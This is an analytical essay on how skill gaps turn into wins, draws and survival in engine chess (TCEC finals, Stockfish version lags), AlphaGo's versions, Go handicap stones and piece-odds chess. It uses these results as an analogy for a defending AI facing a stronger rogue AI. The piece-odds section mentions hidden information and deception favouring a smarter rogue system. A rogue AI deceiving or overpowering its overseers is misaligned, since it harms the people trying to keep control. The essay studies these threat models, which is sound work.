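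Some rival explanations look weak. If players had just been rusty or cautious after a long break, the effect should have faded, but it lasted until the data ended in late 2023. In 36 of the 38 months from October 2020, the draw rate was higher than in any pre-pandemic month in the data. The paper also found no change to the rules on draws that would fit the timing. The better engine is a plausible cause, but the timing alone can't separate its effect from that of everything else that changed in 2020.

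## Stockfish against Leela: how unequal openings bring decisive games back

Engines as strong as AlphaZero rarely lose from a level position, so their results can hide a difference in skill. Organisers of engine tournaments have struggled with this for years, because a championship needs a winner. They now start games from biased openings, which already favour one side.

The best-known engine tournament is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which began in 2010. Each season ends with a 100-game final between the two best engines. Since 2019 these have usually been Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The organisers choose 50 openings, and the engines play each one twice, once with each colour. The engines get plenty of time to think. Half the games in the Season 25 final lasted more than four hours and 21 minutes, according to My TCEC Experience's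 *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023).

In its guide to the openings, TCEC explains that strong, closely matched engines with long thinking times would draw nearly 90% of their games if the openings favored neither side. If 95 of the 100 games in a final were draws, the champion might have won three and lost two. Even two identical engines would produce a winner, because five decisive games can't split evenly. Engines also repeat themselves when they choose their own openings. In one old test between leading engines, 88% of 100 games fell into five standard opening categories.

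### What a game pair reveals

A single win from a biased opening is poor evidence of skill, because the opening may have caused the win. Having each engine play both sides removes that doubt. Suppose Black's position is difficult but can be held. If engine A wins with White and draws with Black, it wins the pair by 1.5 points to 0.5. Both engines had the same advantage once, and only A turned it into a win. If White wins both games, or both games are draws, the pair is tied.

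Stockfish won the Season 19 final in 2020 by 18 wins to nine, with 73 draws. Chessprogramming Wiki's *TCEC Season 19* counts the match in pairs, of which Stockfish won ten and Leela won one. White won both games in eight pairs, and both games were drawn in the other 31. So eight of Leela's nine wins came from openings that Stockfish also won with White.

The pairs are much better evidence than the games. If the engines were equal, one of them would win at least 10 of 11 decided pairs only about 1% of the time. If we ignored the pairing and treated the 27 decisive games as independent, equal engines would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about 12% of the time.

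But a tied pair can still include a loss for the defender. In the eight pairs that White swept, each engine lost a game. Pairs are good for measuring skill, but if a defender must never lose, we have to look at the individual games.

### Season 20: the same engines, two different matches

The Season 20 final, which ended in early 2021, was close to an experiment on opening bias because its openings ran from the least biased to the most biased. Grandmaster Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* follows the match game by game. Stockfish and Leela each won five of the first 70 games. In the last 30, Stockfish won nine and lost three.

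| | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Draw rate | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games 1–70 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 86% | 50% |
| Games 71–100 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Whole match | 14 | 78 | 8 | 78% | 53% |

Converted with the Elo formula, the gap is zero in the first part of the match and about 70 points in the last.

Going by Sadler's account, Stockfish and Leela each won three of the 35 pairs in the first 70 games. White won both games in two other pairs, and both games were drawn in the remaining 27. Counting by pairs therefore shows no Stockfish lead, but with only six decided pairs, only a large difference in skill would show up reliably.

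The 9–3 finish is weak evidence on its own that Stockfish was the stronger engine. If two equal engines played 12 decisive games, one or the other would win at least nine about 15% of the time. But Sadler notes that Stockfish had also pulled away late in the Season 19 final, and he thinks it was better both at winning good positions and at holding bad ones.

Game 97, late in the match, shows how a defence can fail. Leela had Black in a sharp Sicilian and put White's advantage at a moderate 0.86, when Stockfish already put it at 4.21. Leela brought its king to the centre to stop a dangerous pawn, and Stockfish won. A defender that underestimates how bad its position is may choose a plan it would otherwise have rejected.

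The ordering of the openings wasn't perfect either. White won both games of the third pair, even though the openings at that stage should have been close to level. Sadler had studied that position and knew that AlphaZero gave White an expected score of 77.3%, but Stockfish needed a very deep search to detect White's advantage. An estimate of how biased an opening is therefore also depends on the strength of the player or engine making it.

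### Why openings near the border work best

Real engines make errors, so in openings near the border between drawn and won, White wins some games and Black draws others. We can roughly calculate the results near this border using the evaluation scale described earlier, on which 1.0 means that White beats an equal opponent half the time.

If the stronger engine's extra skill is worth 0.1 on that scale, it wins with White as often as if White's advantage were 0.1 larger, and its opponent wins with White as often as if the advantage were 0.1 smaller. This calculation leaves out wins by Black, which are very rare from biased openings.

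| White's advantage | Stronger engine wins with White | Weaker engine wins with White | Stronger engine wins the pair | Weaker engine wins the pair | Pair tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 84.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.3% | 37.7% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 95.3% | 88.2% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 84.6% |
| 2.0 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 98.5% |

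At an opening evaluation of 0.2, close to the normal starting position, both engines can draw as Black, so nearly every pair of games ends in two draws. At 2.0, nearly every pair ends in two White wins. Around 1.0, a small difference in accuracy often decides whether Black draws or loses.

In every row, the stronger engine wins about 2.7 times as many pairs as it loses, but the share of pairs with a winner varies. The same extra skill therefore produces a gap of 43 Elo points when White's advantage is 1.0 and only three points when it is 0.2.

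The constant 0.1 is a simplification, because some positions suit one engine's style and a lead in skill may count for more in complicated positions. But organisers who want informative games aim for roughly this region. TCEC describes its chosen openings as neither hopelessly drawish nor so one-sided that Black has no chance. In its top league, the last stage before the final, evaluations of about 0.50 to 0.80 were common, and in the final they sometimes passed 1.00. Those figures come from older engines, whose scales don't exactly match the current one.

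### The finals up to 2026

In balanced chess, stronger engines draw more. TCEC finals have gone the other way, although the engines kept improving.

| Season | Final ended | Stockfish's opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2019 | Leela | 7 | 79 | 14 | 46.5% |
| 18 | 2020 | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 | 53.5% |
| 20 | 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53.0% |
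| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52.0% |
| 27 | 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5% |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5% |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59.0% |

The most likely reason is the choice of openings. TCEC's guide, written when draws were more common, gave a target of 65% to 80% draws in the final. None of the last five finals has had more than 52%. The opponent changed too. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* describes Reckless as a relative newcomer that ended the long run of finals between Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish's lead is hard to compare between seasons because both the openings and the opponents changed.

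Stockfish also lost more games, with eight losses in Season 20 and 23 in Season 29, even though it won the later match by a larger margin. A stronger player loses quite often to a weaker one when it starts from a bad enough position.

My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela lost game 43 of the Season 28 final by running out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a bug in its time management. Rare breakdowns like this barely affect a rating, which measures average results under normal conditions, but they matter more to a defender that must not lose even once.

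### What a lag of one version costs

TCEC pits different engines against each other, so it isn't obvious how to state their gap in months. Successive versions of Stockfish are better for that. The newest, Stockfish 19, came out on 5 September 2026, about seven months after Stockfish 18. These are the gains that the developers announced for each major version over the one before:

| Version | Announced Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
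|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 15 | 36 | 9 |
| Stockfish 16 | Up to 50 | Up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | Up to 46 | Up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | Up to 46 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | Up to 44 | More than 3 |

A larger Elo gain doesn't always come with a better ratio of game pairs won to lost. Stockfish 15 gained fewer Elo points than Stockfish 19 but had a much better ratio. Different test conditions could explain this, since openings further from the border produce more tied pairs and so a smaller Elo gap for the same ratio. The announcement for Stockfish 19, copied in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), doesn't name the openings and links its two figures to separate test runs, so the figures may not describe the same games.

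The same games can give two different Elo gaps, depending on whether the score counts single games or pairs. NextChessMove ran 20,000 games from biased openings between a September 2025 build of Stockfish and an older version, apparently Stockfish 15. The newer build won 8,183 games, drew 9,557 and lost 2,260, a gap of 106 points. It won 6,154 pairs, tied 3,534 and lost 312, a gap of 232 points.

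The most useful results on the effect of a lag come from Pohl (2026), an independent tester who names his openings and publishes draw rates. He has Stockfish 19 play 3,000 games against each older version. Each engine gets 30 minutes per game plus five seconds per move, and every pair of games starts from a biased opening in his UHO collection. The wins and losses below are calculated from his scores and draw rates.

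| Older version | Months behind Stockfish 19 | Score | Wins | Draws | Losses | Losses when playing Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | 7 | 45.8% | 13% | 65% | 22% | About 43% |
| Stockfish 17 | 24 | 41.6% | 10% | 63% | 27% | About 53% |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 30 | 39.5% | 8% | 62% | 29% | About 59% |
| Stockfish 16 | 38 | 36.9% | 8% | 58% | 34% | About 68% |

On Pohl's list, Stockfish 18 is 30 Elo points behind Stockfish 19, compared with the announced "up to 44", and Stockfish 16 is 94 points behind Stockfish 19. Over these three years, an engine one year behind has been roughly 30 Elo points weaker in games that start from biased openings.

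The last column is a close estimate. Black won only 39 of the 27,000 games in Pohl's whole set, so nearly all of the older versions' losses came when they had Black. Black often loses from these openings even without a lag. Stockfish 19 and a development version from October 2026 were almost equal, and each lost about 37% of its games with Black. A lag of seven months adds about six percentage points to the chance of losing, and a lag of 38 months adds about 31.

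An engine three years out of date almost never lost with White, the side the openings favored, although it won much less often than Stockfish 19 did. For a defender that only has to avoid defeat, playing the favored side helped far more than three years of development did.

The calculation in the previous table of openings gives a rough estimate of how much the same lags would affect results from a balanced start. It fits Pohl's results if the newer version's extra skill is worth about 0.07 for the seven-month lag and 0.24 for the 38-month lag. In both cases, the implied average advantage for White is about 0.9, close to the border. For a balanced start, the calculation instead sets White's advantage at 0.2 and allows for the occasional win by Black.

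| Lag | Older version loses, balanced start | Older version loses, Pohl's openings | Elo gap, balanced start | Elo gap, Pohl's openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | About 19% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 months | 1.4% | 22% | About 3 | 30 |
| 38 months | 3.3% | 34% | About 10 | 94 |

The figures for balanced openings are estimates and would change if the benefit of skill varied with the opening. They also apply only to engines as strong as today's. But a roughly tenfold difference in the chance of losing is large enough that the conclusion should hold even if the estimates are quite inaccurate. A three-year lag is easily tolerable for a player who starts level and has to survive one game, but much less so for one who starts on the edge of defeat.

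The lag can also be measured in thinking time. The Stockfish team says version 17 could analyse games at about the same quality as version 14, released about three years earlier, but at least six times faster. A player using the older version could therefore make up the difference by thinking roughly six times as long, if the extra computing power was available and the rules allowed it.

### AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish

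The lags discussed so far have involved steady improvements to one program, but a new method can open a gap much faster. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero's score was therefore 64%, which corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo points.

About two years later, Stockfish's developers announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. If we simply add the gaps, Stockfish 11 was about 50 points stronger than AlphaZero had been in 2017, so the developers had caught up in that time.

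That sum is less reliable than it looks, because AlphaZero never played Stockfish 11, and a gap between two versions of Stockfish may not carry over to a very different opponent. In the 2017 match, each side also had a fixed minute per move instead of a normal clock, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for critical ones. And catching up later doesn't help a defender who has to survive the first two years. During the match itself, Stockfish avoided defeat in 72% of games.

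### Why engine and human ratings don't mix

Popular accounts often compare an engine rating of around 3700 with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. For that 818-point gap, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.9%. This is not the chance that the best human beats the best engine, or that a defender so far behind survives.

Even if the rating gap were right, an expected score of 0.9% could mean nine wins in 1,000 games or 18 draws and no wins. The bigger problem is the gap itself, because FIDE's ratings come from people playing people, modern engine ratings come from engines playing engines, and very few serious games connect the two groups today.

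Pohl states that engines no longer have "realistic" human ratings, and he calls his unit Celo, for computer Elo, to avoid confusion. He sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates every other rating relative to it. If he had chosen 2905, the list would work just as well, but Stockfish would appear about as strong as Carlsen.

Other testers use different anchors. Stockfish 18 is rated 3875 on Pohl's list and 3804 on Schröder's list for faster games (*Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*). The lists differ by more than a constant, since Schröder puts Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 17.1 by 28 points and Pohl puts it ahead by 18.

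| Rating used for the engine | Gap to 2882 | Human's expected score from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3700 | 818 | 0.9% |
| 3804 | 922 | 0.5% |
| 3905 | 1,023 | 0.3% |

The human's apparent chances vary by a factor of three here, depending mostly on which number a tester picked as a starting point.

The gaps between engines also depend on the openings and the thinking time. Biased openings produce wider gaps than balanced ones, so an engine rating list based on balanced games would have a smaller gap between the top and bottom engines. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Playing Strength*, relative strength doesn't strictly carry over from one time control to another. Engines that search quickly may do well in short games, for example, and lose some of that lead in longer ones.

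Measuring the gap between humans and engines would require games in which both sides score enough points. Under normal conditions the human would probably score too few, so testers would have to handicap the engine with less time or, as in the piece-odds games discussed below, with missing pieces. The Stockfish team has estimated that version 11, on a four-core processor, would be about equal to the human world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time. This estimate, which did not come from a match, would give the engine about seven seconds against a champion with two hours.

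## AlphaGo's versions and handicap stones: a skill gap in a game with almost no draws

A slightly weaker chess engine can usually still draw, but Go games almost never end in a draw, so even a small difference in skill affects who wins. In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays on the board unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it. Under Chinese rules, each player counts the points their stones occupy or enclose at the end, and the higher total wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi.

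### Half a point is enough

Komi, the points White receives for moving second, usually includes a half point, which makes a tie (jigo) impossible. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes matches under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. The board has 361 points, so if the players divide all of them, Black wins with 185 and loses with 184. Chess players in trouble often force a draw by repeating positions, but Go's rules forbid this.

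In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50 points. In one of AlphaGo's training games against itself, White won by half a point after several battles all over the board.

To see how much this matters, suppose the stronger of two players finishes three points ahead on average, and the margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first row below gives the results under normal rules, and the second gives the results if any margin under 50 points were a draw.

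| Rule | Stronger side wins | Draws | Weaker side wins | Weaker side avoids defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every half point counts | 56% | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Margins under 50 points are draws | 0.9% | 98.7% | 0.4% | 99.1% |

The players' skill is the same in both rows, but the rating gap is 42 Elo points in the first and two in the second. The invented rule makes Go behave like top-level chess, where a player wins only if their advantage passes a threshold. Without draws, a rating gap in Go converts directly into a chance of survival.

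DeepMind relied on this sensitivity in training. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A 55% score means a gap of 35 Elo points, and a network no better than the old one would pass by luck only about 2% of the time. This test would be useless in chess at the 97.9% draw rate that AlphaZero reached with one minute per move, because even a network that won every decisive game would score only 51%.

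### Four versions in two years

AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go. Silver and colleagues compare four versions. The first three learned partly from games between human experts. The fourth, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

| Version | Date | Result against humans | Processors used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
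| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (publication) | None reported | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

(GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.)

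AlphaGo Zero came in two sizes. The smaller one trained for three days and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, a result that Google DeepMind (2017) included in its announcement and Scientific American led with. The larger one trained for about 40 days, was rated 5,185 and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The 89–11 result is more useful for measuring a gap because both sides won some games.

The larger AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points above Master. For that gap, the Elo formula predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. Chance alone would often change such a result by three or four games, so the agreement is good.

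The prediction was also based on games outside the match. The ratings came from a tournament with five seconds per move, while each side in the 100-game match had two hours plus extra time, so the gap between the two programs held up when they had much more time per move. The match doesn't test whether rating gaps add up across several programs, since AlphaGo Zero and Master had also played each other in the tournament.

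The match result also helps settle an inconsistency in the paper. The printed rating equation uses powers of e instead of powers of 10, which would give a 62% chance of winning at a 200-point gap, but the paper gives 75%. The printed equation would also predict only 69 wins against Master. The usual formula, with powers of 10, fits both the 75% figure and the match result much better.

### What a lag of a few months cost

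The ratings and dates give the expected score of each older version against its successor, and of the oldest against the newest.

| Older version | Newer version | Months between them | Rating gap | Older version's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Lee | 5 | 595 | 3.2% |
| Lee | Master | 10 | 1,119 | 0.16% |
| Master | Zero | 9 | 327 | 13% |
| Fan | Zero | 24 | 2,041 | 0.0008% |

A five-month lag left AlphaGo Fan winning about one game in 32, and a ten-month lag left AlphaGo Lee winning about one in 630. Master's nine-month lag behind Zero lowered its win rate much less. The true lag was probably shorter than nine months, because AlphaGo Zero must have finished training some time before DeepMind published the paper.

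From October 2015 to January 2017, AlphaGo gained an average of 114 Elo points a month. At that pace, a defender would win 34% of its games if it were one month behind, 12% at three months and 2% at six months. A defender that could accept a 10% chance of survival could lag by a little over three months. In the chess tests with biased openings, an engine a year behind was only about 30 points weaker, for an expected score of 46%.

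That average doesn't show how AlphaGo improved. To find out what AlphaGo Zero's design contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and gave each the same search procedure. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 points. AlphaGo Lee had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and combining the two added about 600 more. Each change added about as many points as AlphaGo gained in the five months between its Fan and Lee versions.

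A defender that lacks a new method can't easily make up for it with more hardware. AlphaGo Lee lost 100–0 to AlphaGo Zero despite running on 12 times as many TPUs. But the defender may catch up quickly once it learns the method. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of training to overtake AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months.

Searching ahead during the game mattered more than either design change. Silver and colleagues also rated AlphaGo Zero's network without its five seconds of search per move, so that it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below that of AlphaGo Fan, a version from two years earlier.

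### One family of programs

Most of these ratings come from games among the four AlphaGo versions, which share many ideas. The later versions improved largely by playing against themselves. A new version may learn to exploit patterns in earlier versions' play, which would raise its rating without improving it as much against other opponents.

Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They also fixed the ratings of some older Go programs at previously published values. But Master and Zero are connected to human players only through the two earlier versions, so any remaining bias would affect their ratings most.

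This makes comparisons with people uncertain. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the rating of Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. AlphaGo Zero's rating was nearly 1,500 points higher, which implies that Ke Jie would win about one game in 5,000. Nobody has played enough games to check that. A single rating can also fail to reflect particular weaknesses, such as those that led KataGo to lose to far weaker opponents.

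The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) uses the lead over the best humans as one measure of an achievement, and ranks DeepMind's results in Go and in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, above AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish. But an Elo lead depends on the game as well as on skill. Stockfish's many draws kept the gap in that match to 100 points, while a Go program that won none of 100 games would have no draws to limit the gap.

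### What a 100–0 score leaves open

When one side wins every game, the score sets a minimum for the rating gap but no maximum. The table shows how likely a 100–0 result would be at different true gaps.

| True rating gap | Weaker side's chance of winning one game | Chance of a 100–0 result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1% | 0.007% |
| 600 | 3.1% | 4% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 90% |
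| 2,000 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

So the smaller AlphaGo Zero was probably at least 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The match can't show whether the gap was 1,200 points or 2,000.

This hardly matters to a defender facing a single contest, because it would almost certainly lose either way. It matters more for deciding whether catching up is worthwhile. A defender 600 points behind that gains 400 points goes from winning 3% of its games to winning 24%. A defender 2,000 points behind that gains 400 points still wins only one game in 10,000.

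Results against people saturate in the same way. If the best humans are rated about 3,700, both Master and Zero would have had a better than 90% chance of winning 60 games in a row against them. The 60–0 record therefore couldn't have shown which program was stronger, yet Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. Chess reached this point long ago, and Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion.

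### Handicap stones

When two Go players are too unequal for even games, the weaker one traditionally takes Black and places extra stones on the board before White's first move. The number of stones the weaker player needs to win about half the games measures the skill gap. A defending AI might have a similar head start if it held an advantage before the conflict began, such as more computing power or control of the networks that the attacker needed.

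Amateur ranks are based on handicap stones. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then count up from 1 dan. Each rank is worth about one stone, so a 3-dan player gives a 1-dan player two stones. Professionals have their own dan grades, which are much closer together in strength.

The European Go Federation's ratings follow the same idea. A 1-dan player is rated about 2100, and each rank is 100 points. Dave de Vos, who designed the current system and posts as gennan, explains in the forum thread *Revised European go ratings* that this should hold at every level.

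A handicap of H stones raises the weaker player's rating in the calculation by

100 × (H − 0.5)

De Vos confirmed this rule in another thread, *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*. The half comes from komi, the points White gets in an even game to cancel Black's advantage of moving first. In a one-stone handicap, Black moves first and White gets no komi, which is worth about half a move to Black. Each further stone is worth a whole move. If about seven points of komi balance half a move, a full stone is worth roughly 14 points on the board.

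### The same 100 points at different levels

The federation's database has used the current formula since 4 April 2021, according to European Go Database's *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. The code in Docs.rs' *skillratings 0.29.0*, a software library for rating calculations, contains the formula. In simplified form, the odds of player A beating player B are

((3300 − B's rating) / (3300 − A's rating))^7

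When a player rated 2100 meets one rated 2000, the stronger player's odds of winning are 1300 divided by 1200, or 1.083, raised to the seventh power. That comes to 1.75 to 1, so the stronger player wins 64% of the games. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs 100 points apart.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Stronger player wins | Equivalent gap on the ordinary Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|
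| 500 (16 kyu) | 600 | 56% | 44 |
| 1000 (11 kyu) | 1100 | 58% | 54 |
| 1500 (6 kyu) | 1600 | 60% | 70 |
| 2000 (1 kyu) | 2100 | 64% | 97 |
| 2600 (6 dan) | 2700 | 75% | 187 |
| 2800 (professional) | 2900 | 83% | 271 |

One stone is a slight edge among beginners and a large one among professionals. The European Go Database's *EGF Official ratings system*, which describes the formula used before 2021, explains that stronger players play more consistently.

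In a game between two 11-kyu players, the lead may swing by dozens of points several times, so a 14-point head start is easily lost. Assuming again that final margins follow a bell curve, the table implies a standard deviation of about 72 points for players around 11 kyu and 21 points for players around 6 dan. The stronger players make smaller errors, which are less likely to cancel the same head start.

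The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, which is that a 100-point gap favors the stronger player more at higher ratings. Under the old formula, the stronger player's chance of winning at that gap rose from 62% when the weaker player was rated 100 to 81% when the weaker player was rated 2700. The new formula gives 56% and 78%. The online *Elo Win Probability Calculator* describes the conversions used by the European and American federations as very unrealistic, though that criticism may refer to the older European formula.

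The formula also gives the size of the head start that would offset a given difference in results. In each row below, the stronger player would have 10-to-1 odds of winning an even game, a gap of 400 points on the ordinary Elo scale.

| Weaker player's rating | Stronger player's rating | Stones that make the game even |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1285 | 8.3 |
| 1000 | 1645 | 6.9 |
| 1500 | 2005 | 5.5 |
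| 2000 | 2364 | 4.1 |
| 2500 | 2724 | 2.7 |
| 2900 | 3012 | 1.6 |

A weak player who loses ten of every 11 games needs a handicap of about eight stones to have an even chance, while a professional who loses that often needs fewer than two. Strong players lose most of their games against opponents who are only slightly stronger, but a small head start makes up for the gap.

### How many stones the best humans need

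A few top professionals have taken handicap stones against programs. In January 2018, Ke Jie took two stones against Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, and lost. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won the first with two stones, lost the second without a handicap, and lost the third with two stones. In the handicap games Lee also gave HanDol 7.5 points of komi, so his head start was smaller than two stones normally provide.

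Three handicap games are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that two stones were roughly enough to give a top professional some chance against the programs of that time. Go programs have improved since then, so a professional would probably need more stones today.

Before AlphaGo, professionals often guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. This was only opinion, because nobody has worked out perfect play on a full-sized board. The European formula implies a similar figure. Under it, a player's odds of winning grow without limit as their rating approaches 3300, so 3300 acts as a ceiling. On its older scale, the federation provisionally rated 9-dan professionals, the highest grade, at 2940. The 360 points between them and the ceiling are worth about four stones. But this is weak support for the professionals' guess, because the formula is meant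 for European tournament players, most of them amateurs.

The formula also converts AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best humans into stones. A lead of 1,500 ordinary Elo points over a player rated 2940 comes to about three stones. This applies the formula to players far stronger than those it was designed for, and self-play bias may have inflated the lead, so the true number could be lower. If the estimate is roughly right, a professional who would win one even game in 5,600 would win half the games with a three-stone head start. Three stones can offset such a large gap because each stone is worth several hundred Elo points near the formula's ceiling.

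## Chess with pieces removed: how much material offsets a skill gap

Chess players can handicap a game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before it begins. This is called piece odds, and it serves the same purpose as handicap stones in Go. Such games are relevant to a defender that is less capable than its attacker but has more resources.

Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, compared humanity fighting an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He argued that working through the details of such a fight was pointless, because "you just cannot expect to win ...". The blogger titotal replied in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* by playing against the chess engine Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed.

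### An amateur with an extra queen

According to an online calculator, titotal's Lichess ratings were equivalent to about 1100 on FIDE's scale. Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the weaker side about a 1 in 1.3 million chance. For each handicap, titotal deleted pieces in Lichess's board editor and played the site's strongest computer setting, which searched 22 moves deep and took one second per move.

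| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's win rate | Win rates that fit the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | About 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| Rook | About 50 | 2% | 0.1% to 11% |

(The last column is a 95% confidence interval.) titotal also tried a few games with an extra knight and lost them all.

With the extra queen, titotal won by avoiding gross blunders and trading pieces at every chance. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, titotal started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had traded off their knights and bishops, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

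The extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and Stockfish had usually erased most of titotal's lead before the rook became active.

If we take the ratings at face value, the queen was worth about 2,800 Elo points to titotal, the two bishops about 2,450 and the rook about 1,800. These values are very rough because human and engine ratings don't share a scale. The experiment also had only one player, who was learning to use the handicaps along the way, and the rook games ended with the first win.

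Miles's argument still fails as a general claim, because an amateur who would essentially never win an even game won nine out of ten with an extra queen. titotal concluded that a less intelligent but more controllable AI, working with people, might beat a much more intelligent rogue one. titotal also acknowledged that the experiment couldn't show what advantage would be equivalent to a queen in such a conflict, where hidden information and deception would favour the smarter side.

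### Playing the position and playing the opponent

The bigger problem with the experiment was the choice of engine. Stockfish picks the move that holds up best against the strongest replies, which works well from a level position but is a poor way to come back from a queen down against an amateur.

The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between equilibrium and exploitative play. An equilibrium player picks at random, with equal odds for each option, and can't be exploited, but also gains nothing from a bad opponent. Against somebody who throws rock every time, this player scores only 50%, while an exploitative player who always throws paper wins every round. Exploitative play is risky because an opponent who notices the pattern can switch to scissors.

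A side that is a queen down loses against perfect replies whatever it plays, so an engine that expects good replies has little reason to prefer a move that sets a hard problem. Suppose one move leaves a human opponent many safe answers, and the human makes a serious error 2% of the time. Another move gives up a further pawn but leaves only one good answer, which the human misses 20% of the time. If a choice like this comes up ten times in a game, the human makes at least one serious error in 18% of games when the engine always picks the first kind of move, and in 89% when it always picks the second.

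The team behind Leela Chess Zero built programs that play the second way. The team first tried a setting called contempt, which tells the engine that its opponent is weaker. This worked when the engine was missing a knight, but it worked less well as more pieces were removed. In *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the team says the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back into existence.

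Starting in 2024, volunteers trained networks for odds games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, describes the method in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025). A Leela network plays with a piece missing against a network trained to imitate people, for 100,000 to 400,000 games or more, and the two never swap colours. The network trained on these games therefore learns to play odds chess for one side and to predict human moves for the other, and its search can look for moves that people are likely to miss.

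*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that programs playing at odds improved with more search up to a point, then got worse as their moves came to resemble those of an ordinary strong engine. A deep enough search finds the refutation of each trick, so the engine drops even tricks that a human would have fallen for. The paper's remedy is to stop the search from improving the opponent's predicted replies beyond a set point, which gained the odds programs about 150 Elo points against people online.

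A defending AI might not make human errors, so it matters whether these methods work only on people. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the odds programs, says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that they also work against other programs. He reports that the odds programs do far better than any normal engine when giving odds to programs trained on human games. He thinks the advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines, though "still clearly true". One reason it remains is that a side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent. He gave no scores for those tests.

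### Knight odds against grandmasters

The first serious test came in March 2024, before the specialised networks existed. David Navara, a grandmaster rated 2688, took an extra knight against a regular Leela network with contempt and won by 7 points to 3. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, says Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the program's games, and settled on five rules:

1. Keep the king safe.
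2. Exchange queens when possible.
3. Keep the position simple and quiet.
4. Avoid creating lasting weaknesses.
5. Watch the clock.

The specialised network did much better. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won an unofficial 18-game match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Forum posts give 19 wins, three draws and two losses, which might include six extra games, but the project's own page is the better record. The best earlier result by an engine at similar odds and speed was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches with grandmasters.

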